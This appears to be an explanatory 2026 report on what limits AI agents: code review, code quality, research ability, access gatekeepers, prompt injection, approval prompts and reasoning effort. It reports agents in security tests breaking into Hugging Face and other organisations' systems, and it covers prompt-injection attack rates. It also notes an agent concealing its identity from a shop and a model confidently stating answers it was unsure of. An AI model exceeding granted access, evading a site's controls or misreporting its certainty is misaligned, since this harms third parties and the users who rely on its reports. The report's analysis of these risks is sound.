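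METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would not merge about half of the AI-written pull requests that pass SWE-bench's tests. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that their projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for their strictness. The finding of about half includes this adjustment.

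Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported bug even though they passed the tests.

METR doesn't present this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer objects, and METR expects better instructions to remove many of the complaints about quality. But the study favoured the agents in one respect, because maintainers ignored missing tests they would normally have asked for.

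The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. Its improvement over Claude Opus 4 came mostly from better code quality, so the share of unwelcome changes may well be lower for today's models. METR found some evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR compared only models that led the benchmark when they were released.

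### Code that has to be changed again

A maintainer's review covers one change, but most programs go through hundreds. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tests how well agents can keep extending their own code. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two other languages, then search by code structure, and so on. An agent that writes its first version only for Python will have to rewrite much of it later. At each stage, the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

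GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. No model completed a whole problem. The score is low partly because each stage repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when only the current stage's tests were counted, and 66.8% on the core tests, which cover features that the instructions explicitly state or show.

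The researchers also measured whether the code became harder to work with, using a metric called structural erosion. Each function has a "mass", which is its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 16 has a mass of 160, and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 4 each have the same mass in total. A program made of all eleven would have an erosion of 0.5, about the average for GPT-5.5.

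Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, as agents kept adding conditions to already complicated functions. On average, the agents' code was about twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects written by humans, which got worse more slowly. Asking agents to write clean code improved their first version but didn't slow the decline, and it made each stage about 12% more expensive.

Orlanski and colleagues show that agents' code deteriorates, but it is less clear how much harm this does. Scores on the core tests fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. Erosion might explain some of that fall, but later stages also require harder features in a larger program. Erosion also varied widely between models, from 0.49 for GPT-5.5 to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7, so some of the problem is specific to particular models. The study doesn't include models released since the summer.

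Evidence from real projects is less alarming. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI and found no broad decline in code quality. Bug fixes rose by 13.3% just after adoption, but the increase was not statistically significant and the number then gradually fell. However, average activity in these projects had dropped from 19.2 recorded changes a month to 7.7, so most of them were not going through the rapid series of changes that SlopCodeBench tests.

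### What happens inside companies

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
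|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not have caused all of it. He et al. compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these estimates are too low because the methods treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general trend. The evidence that AI raised output is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

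Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total.

The extra code caused no obvious damage either. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these checks would miss a fault that appears a year later, or code that slowly becomes harder to change. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound for the industry.

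More code doesn't bring a matching increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan summary. At the top of that range, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which also discusses the study, adds that more new applications appeared in software marketplaces, but total use didn't rise correspondingly.

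### Has human review become the limit?

He and colleagues argue that human attention becomes the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. Their data partly support this. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

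Human review didn't stop the company in this study from doubling its output, because the company relaxed its standard. It let AI tools do more of the reviewing, and people approved without comment a larger share of the changes they did review. So human review limits output only as far as a company insists on it. The company may not yet know what problems this has caused.

Other developers have made the same choice to different degrees. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of it. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users caused it. Among developers who ran fleets of agents,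 the rate fell below 30%. But even in early 2024, before such tools were in use, other people had reviewed only about half of these developers' pull requests, so agents can't explain all of the low rate.

Factors other than review also limit output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Old code may be harder to review as well as to write, but the difference suggests agents themselves are less useful there. Faster review also wouldn't give people a reason to use the new applications that Demirer and colleagues counted.

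### Research after the engineering is done

Agents working on the Bun port could use failing tests to see what was left to do, but research has no such list. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

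The agents did all of the research engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The agents did better than the researchers' collaborators had predicted. Nine of the 11 who answered beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

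Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the original authors had tried first, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in data without success and concluded that no method of that kind could work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

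To check whether a different model would do better, the researchers repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and it failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the team hasn't yet reported results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

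Bias probably didn't decide the verdicts, though, because AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. The agents' own reviewing tool didn't recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, rather than redesigning the experiments as they needed to. This suggests models may be better at recognising weak research than at avoiding it, in which case their reviews could help train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

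## What can an agent do only with access that people grant?

To buy printer toner online, an agent needs an account, a means of payment and a shop willing to deal with it. Other people control all three, and they can refuse however capable the agent becomes, as some of the live websites in ClawBench did.

### Following one purchase

If the clerk asks an agent to order toner for the office printer from a large online shop, several people and organisations can stop the order.

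| Who controls access | What they control | Where an able agent may stop |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | Which agents staff may use, and which connectors (ready-made links to company email, files or software) are switched on | It can't look up the printer model, because the administrator hasn't connected the equipment list |
| The clerk | The shop account, files, payment card and approval of single actions | The right cartridge is in the basket, but the clerk is at lunch and hasn't approved the payment |
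| The agent's developer | Safety monitors, and actions that always need confirmation | A monitor mistakes the shop's login page for a risk |
| The website | Logins, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), bot blocking and terms of use | The shop detects an agent and shows a warning |
| The bank | Whether the payment goes through | The bank sends a code to the clerk's phone |
| The law | What a website may forbid, and who is responsible | A court orders the developer to keep its agent out of the shop |

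Permission from one of the six gatekeepers doesn't bind the others. The shop can turn the agent away even if the clerk owns the account and wants the toner. If each gatekeeper let through 90% of orders, independently of the rest, only about 53% of orders would get past all six.

An agent's access can change faster than its capabilities. An administrator can switch on a connector in a minute, and a shop can change its rules overnight, without any change to the model.

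### The grocery order of July 2025

In *ChatGPT Agent*, Lee (2025) described testing the agent that OpenAI had launched the week before. He gave it a picture of a shopping list and asked it to order the groceries from Harris Teeter, an American supermarket chain. The agent identified 15 of the 16 items and found the nearest store, but it struggled with the login page for six minutes and gave up.

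A safety monitor in OpenAI's own system, not the supermarket, had blocked the login page. Harris Teeter belongs to Kroger, so its login form is on Kroger's website, and the monitor classed that page as irrelevant because Lee had never mentioned Kroger. Lee replied that he wanted to log in to the Harris Teeter website, which removed the block but didn't fix the problem with the onions. The page then loaded, he typed his password, and the agent placed the order.

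Lee's test is too old to show how well today's agents shop, but developers still put monitors between an agent and the internet. Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026, has a separate monitoring agent called Sentinel that must approve anything Muse sends out, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026). Such a monitor can be so strict that it stops legitimate errands, as one did for Lee, or so lax that it lets through mistakes and attacks.

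### How websites turn agents away

The oldest way for a website to refuse automated visitors is robots.txt, a public file that lists programs by name and states which pages each may read. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) found that on 22 September Amazon's file barred 99 named agents from the entire site, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity.

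The file is a request that no software enforces, and it works only on programs that identify themselves by name. Meta hasn't published a name for Muse, which drives an ordinary browser, so its sessions look like a normal customer's in a shop's records.

On the night of 20 September, people who sent Meta's agent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions they had accepted as customers. Amazon complained that Meta had never announced that Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had already declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Meta's launch announcement had said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because users' details go into secure storage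 that the agent can use without viewing them.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which usually work with the restaurants' agreement. It also has money at stake, because it earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025 and an agent that goes straight to the right product doesn't look at sponsored ones. One of Amazon's own agents, Buy for Me, purchases goods from other companies' websites, but it identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

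Other companies accept agents as customers. Shopify, which runs online stores for many merchants, confirmed that Muse would be able to complete purchases through its platform. The same agent could therefore buy the clerk's toner from a small shop that uses Shopify but fail to buy it from Amazon. A benchmark that included both purchases would record one success and one failure, even though the agent was equally skilled in both.

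Amazon's rules also give developers little reason to disclose their agents. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site. An agent that obeyed both rules could look at toner but couldn't open the clerk's account to buy it, while one that doesn't identify itself can get further, at least until Amazon detects it.

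### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test of these rules concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in Assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant accessed customers' accounts without Amazon's authorisation and without identifying itself.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

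The dispute is about whose permission counts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the user blocked by the platform* (2026) describes an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided in 2016. The court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords with that company.

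In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney followed similar reasoning and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had the customer's permission but not Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

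On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken either law. In Power Ventures, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform.

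The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and they worried that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

The decision is narrower than some headlines suggested, because it assessed only Amazon's likelihood of winning on the evidence available at that stage and left open claims based on contracts and other laws. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result might be different for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose developer's servers communicate directly with the website. Meta may therefore be at greater legal risk than Perplexity, because Muse runs its own browser on a virtual machine and its visits to a shop may not pass through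 the shopper's computer.

The decision also does not require Amazon to admit agents. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for customers, since Amazon might now have claims against them rather than against Perplexity. He also sees a danger in letting websites write such barriers into contracts, because people could break a site's rules without knowing they existed. But he accepts that a site has legitimate reasons to refuse some visitors, such as hostile ones.

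The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request for a rehearing on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity employees, might be viable.

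In the latest ruling, the judge dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. Those claims are still unproven. The August decision depended on the path information took between the shopper, Perplexity and Amazon, so a different design on phones could change who counts as the visitor.

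### Identity, login and payment standards

A shop that sees an unknown program inside a customer's account can't easily tell an invited agent from a thief with a stolen password. Several technical standards are designed to give the shop something it can check.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, would let a website verify which operator sent an agent. At present, a program identifies itself with a line of text that any other program can copy. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes a public key and the agent signs its requests with the matching secret key. The signature doesn't prove that the clerk approved a particular order, and the website can still refuse an agent whose identity it has confirmed.

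Websites have had a standard for granting access to accounts, OAuth 2.0, since 2012. The clerk logs in on the shop's own page and approves a list of permissions, and the shop issues the agent a token limited to those permissions. An agent might be allowed to read past orders, for example, but not to change the delivery address. The agent never handles the password, and the clerk can cancel the token without changing the password. The shop first has to build a service that accepts such tokens, and a shop that doesn't want agents has little reason to build one. Muse connects through a service's public API where there is one, and otherwise uses the website through its browser. The dispute with Amazon is about access through the browser.

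Payment standards record what the user agreed to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed digital records called mandates. If the clerk is present, they sign the final basket and price. If not, they can sign limits in advance, such as one cartridge for a named printer at no more than $90, and the shop and payment companies can check the order against those limits. In the same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which can restrict a payment token to one seller and a maximum amount.

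A spending limit protects the clerk from a $900 order, but not from an $80 cartridge that doesn't fit the printer. It also makes disputes easier to settle, because the clerk, the shop and the bank can all see what the clerk signed. None of this helps unless the shop supports the standard.

### Why people withhold access

Some mistakes are permanent or expensive to reverse. In ShellBench's freight task, agents recommended incorrect payments, which a manager could still reject. But an agent with access to the company's bank account might already have sent the money.

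Most of what agents do is less risky. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of agents that use its models, based on individual tool calls from thousands of customers and on whole sessions of Claude Code. According to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of the study, 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop and only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 200 actions would include one or two irreversible ones on average. The rate varies widely by task, since an agent that edits a draft may take no irreversible actions, while one that sends email takes one with every message.

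Privacy is another concern. Two Comet users sued Perplexity in November 2026, alleging that the browser recorded which websites they visited even after they turned that tracking off. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that one had used it for banking and medical research, and the other to research a child custody case. No court has tested the allegations yet, but they show how much an agent's developer could learn about people from their everyday browsing.

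### Can developers stop prompt injection?

Prompt injection gives people a reason to withhold access even from an agent that makes no mistakes of its own. An agent has to read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and the model receives that text through the same channel as its user's request, so it cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. A misled agent that can only read public pages may give a bad answer, but one with access to its user's email and bank account could leak documents or send money.

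Attack success rates have fallen a great deal. When Anthropic introduced a Claude extension for Chrome in August 2025, it reported that attacks in its tests succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested newer models in July 2026, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

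| Model and mode (July 2026) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with automatic checks | 0% |
| The same Claude models, without those checks (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with full access | 19.03% |

The average of 0.09% corresponds to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, so the test provides little evidence of how much the automatic checks add for Claude. For GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review cut the success rate by more than two-thirds.

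Anthropic paid for the comparison and sells one of the products in it, so the gap between companies needs independent confirmation. OpenAI had updated its review system by the time Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs didn't test the extra safeguards in either company's browser extension.

Zero successes don't prove that the risk is zero. The 720 attempts on each model were repeats of 72 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a model that resisted all of them could still be vulnerable to as many as 4% of possible attacks. Real attackers choose their attacks deliberately and can study the current models, whereas the attacks in this test had been tuned against an older one, Claude Opus 4.7.

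Attackers can also try many times. If each attempt independently had a 0.09% chance of success, a thousand attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer with millions of users therefore needs a far lower attack success rate than one person would, or a way to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it with scams aimed at people. Anthropic warns that its automatic checks reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

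This makes limited access useful even for a very capable agent, because the limits work whether or not the model detects an attack. If the toner agent has a token for one shop and a $90 spending limit, a successful attack can waste $90 but can't empty the company's account.

### What approval prompts cost

A common compromise is to give the agent access but make it ask the user before risky actions. The main drawback is that this takes the user's time and attention.

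Suppose a task takes 200 actions and the agent asks a clerk to approve one in ten. At 20 seconds each, the 20 approvals take 6 minutes 40 seconds. If the clerk would have needed half an hour to do the task by hand, approvals use up more than a fifth of the time the agent could have saved.

That assumes the clerk sits and waits for each prompt. If the clerk is doing other work and takes five minutes to notice each one, the agent waits 100 minutes in total. The clerk has still spent less than seven minutes on the prompts, but the toner may miss the day's last delivery.

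Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. At that rate, the clerk would reject fewer than one of the 20 prompts on average, and would spend about 11 minutes answering prompts for each rejection. Most of the actions are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention when they are deciding the overall direction of the work.

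Anthropic tested how closely people read permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so repeated prompts appear to make people less attentive.

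A separate automatic classifier, which judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. About 110 got past both. The testers had less to lose than the clerk would, because they were working in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, but the difference is still too large to dismiss.

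Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model graded the harm, and people who choose different modes may do different work.

Many users had already stopped reading prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about typed commands. Without an automatic check, these users would often have no check. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code and left business administrators to decide for their own companies.

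People also let agents do more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to have moved from checking every action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

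The longest Claude Code sessions also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the top 0.1% rising from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45. The length didn't jump when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, some of the apparent limits on agents come from how little users trust them. But users' growing trust isn't evidence that agents deserve it, especially when users approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown.

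In the toner example, the clerk could approve only the final order. One 20-second prompt would replace 20 prompts and appear at the point where a mistake starts to cost money. Automatic checks and limits on the agent's permissions would then be the only safeguards for the other 199 actions.

### When agents exceed their access

Refusing permission doesn't always keep an agent out. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concerns agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches of three organisations during its own security tests. The incidents show that a rule about access limits a capable agent only if the agent follows it or something else enforces it, though agents in hacking tests are a poor guide to what an office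 assistant would do.

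## How far do more reasoning and better tools help?

Developers can reduce some of these failures without retraining the model by letting the agent reason for longer, running it several times and keeping the best result, or giving it better tools. How much this helps depends on the cause of the failure. Longer reasoning may stop an agent from misapplying a rule, but it won't get the agent past a login page.

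### More reasoning before each action

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) describes an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons and lets users choose between the best results and cheaper, faster ones.

At low reasoning effort, the clerk's agent might read an invoice and go straight to the supplier's website. At high effort, it might first write out the clerk's conditions, work out the due date from "payment within 30 days", and notice that two invoices have almost the same number. What the model writes becomes part of its input, so it is less likely to overlook a condition it has just restated than one it read 200 steps ago. It may also reject a bad plan before acting on it, which is easier than undoing the damage.

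A model can only reason about what it has received. It can't work out what is in a closed menu, or in an email that arrives a minute later, by thinking for longer. Longer thinking also makes the agent slower to respond to screens that change by themselves.

In early measurements, more reasoning often failed to improve accuracy. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They tested four models from 2025 at two levels of reasoning effort and compared the results in 36 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. Higher effort left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of them.

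This doesn't show that reasoning is harmful. The 21 include ties, and many of the differences were probably noise, since the airline benchmark has only 50 tasks and one task changes the score by two points. The high setting was also modest. It gave the three Claude models a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, while the OSWorld 2.0 tests of June 2026 let most models write up to 16,000 tokens at a time.

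Newer results are better. Snorkel AI lists two results for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 at each of five effort levels but doesn't say which results belong together. The table pairs them by partial score.

| Effort | Tasks completed (run with higher partial score) | Partial score | Tasks completed (run with lower partial score) | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.8% | 59.1% | 22.3% | 54.9% |
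| Medium | 33.0% | 64.9% | 25.3% | 60.5% |
| High | 36.9% | 68.9% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| Extra high | 33.3% | 73.1% | 30.2% | 67.7% |
| Maximum | 44.3% | 77.7% | 31.4% | 68.3% |

Maximum effort gave the best result in every column, and the partial score rose with each increase in effort. The completion rate fell from 36.9% at high effort to 33.3% at extra high, but this drop may mean very little. The scores of 33.0% and 36.9% match 34 and 38 tasks out of 103, so only a few tasks separate one level from the next. The runs also seem to have left out different tasks. But even if Opus 5 had failed all 11 tasks apparently missing from its best run, it would have completed 39.8% at maximum effort, still more than at high effort.

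Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less. According to Steel.dev, its partial score rose from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at maximum, but its completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task. Opus 5's completion rate rose by at least nine points between low and maximum effort, however its results are paired. For stronger models, this makes XLANG Lab look too pessimistic in concluding from its results in June that extra computation mostly raises partial credit rather than completion.

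XLANG Lab also estimated that, beyond a completion rate of about 14%, each further percentage point took 25,000 to 30,000 more output tokens per task. The estimate comes from comparing GPT-5.5 with two versions of Claude Opus, so it mixes the effect of using more tokens with differences between the models.

Switching to a better model can help more than running an older one at higher effort. In OpenAI's own tests on OSWorld 2.0's offline tasks, listed by Steel.dev, GPT-5.6 Sol had a partial score of 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes per task, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes.

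### Choosing among several attempts

Running an agent several times helps most when a verifier can recognise a good result. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct results and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier accepts 54 correct results and 8 wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the final result will be correct about 87% of the time.

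The same verifier is much less useful on a hard task. If the agent succeeds on only 10% of attempts, then out of 100 attempts the verifier accepts 9 correct results and 18 wrong ones, so two out of three accepted results are wrong. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change that ratio.

Coding agents often have a good verifier in the project's tests. For office work, the verifier may have to be another model or the agent itself, and a model's confidence in its own answer can be misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

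Repeated attempts also require a safe environment. A tester can run each attempt in a fresh copy of a virtual machine and discard the failures. On a live website, each attempt can have lasting effects, so an agent that makes three attempts to order toner may place three orders.

### Voting and disagreement

Without a verifier, the harness can run the agent three times and take the most common answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this on 200 questions that require combining facts from several passages. Four models each answered every question ten times, using tools to search for and read passages. Mehta then drew sets of three from these runs.

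| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a majority vote | Questions on which all three runs agree | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 55.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 64.7% | 73.4% |

Voting added between 0.1 and 2.0 points, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier research that Mehta cites, where models reasoned to an answer without taking actions. Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong action commits an agent to a wrong path, and that separate runs tend to make the same mistake, which voting can't correct when most runs share it.

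If Claude had had an 81.5% chance of answering each question correctly, a majority vote of three answers would have been right about 91% of the time. It was right only 82.2% of the time because Claude's mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Mehta classified 61% of Claude's errors as consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's, and Llama gained the most from voting. Some of the consistent errors came from the grading, though. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong differed from the official answer only in form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

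Disagreement between runs is more useful as a warning. By the figures in the table, a person who reviewed every question on which Claude's three runs disagree would review 38% of the questions and catch about 58% of the mistakes. That is better than reviewing 38% at random, but still a lot of work, since the majority answer was right on about 73% of those questions.

Asking the model how confident it is works less well than checking whether repeated runs disagree. When a question the agent got right was paired with one it got wrong, disagreement between five runs identified the wrong one 65% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. The models' stated confidence identified it 48% to 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

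Gemini's unanimous answers were hardly more accurate than its others, but it was more accurate when its ten runs followed fewer different sequences of actions. It was right 86.5% of the time when they followed at most two sequences, and 41.2% of the time when they followed four or more. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more sequences and more errors. Among questions that were easy for most models, the gap shrank to 16.5 points. The number of sequences is still useful for deciding which results to check, because answers to hard questions need checking too.

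Mehta's evidence comes from older models and from questions with short answers. Runs are harder to compare when the result is a spreadsheet or a presentation, because two good versions can differ in many harmless ways.

### Clicking or running commands

A command line or API removes grounding errors, because the agent names what it wants instead of pointing at it. It also cuts the number of steps, since one script can replace many clicks. If each step succeeded 98% of the time, cutting a task from 27 steps to 9 would raise the chance of finishing it from 58% to 83%. The harness can also usually detect when a command has finished, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether a window has loaded. In XLANG Lab's runs of OSWorld 2.0, waiting made up 13.9% of all actions.

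Commands introduce their own errors, because the agent can choose the wrong tool or give the right tool the wrong argument. If its script reads 03/04 as 4 March when the supplier meant 3 April, it can mark hundreds of invoices as overdue in a second, with no error message. A wrong argument may be harder to notice than a wrong click, which is often visible in the next screenshot.

Even good agents often make such mistakes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* includes benchmarks on programming scientific algorithms and on reproducing the results of research papers. In both, at least one tool call failed in almost every run, even when the agent completed the task. Agents can therefore recover from most failed calls, at least when the tool returns an error they can read.

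An agent that works through code can also miss information that a person would see on the screen. GPT-5.5 relied on code more than the other agents that XLANG Lab examined on OSWorld 2.0, and it scored zero on 19% of tasks, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 4.7. But it did worse when a requirement appeared only in the visible interface, and it completed one task fewer than Opus 4.7 overall. MiniMax M3, which often switched between code and clicking, scored zero on 45%. XLANG Lab suggests that the switching itself causes failure, but each model was run only once, and it is just as likely that a weak agent switches because its first approach isn't working.

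An agent can also use fewer rounds within the graphical interface by sending several actions at once instead of waiting for a new screenshot after each. For Claude Opus 4.7, this cut the average run on OSWorld 2.0 from 318 rounds to 161 and raised completion from 13.9% to 18.2%, although the partial score stayed at 49%. Completion for Opus 4.8 rose from 18.5% to 20.6%. However, the agent chooses the later actions before seeing the results of the earlier ones, so batching suits a form with fixed fields better than a page with moving advertisements.

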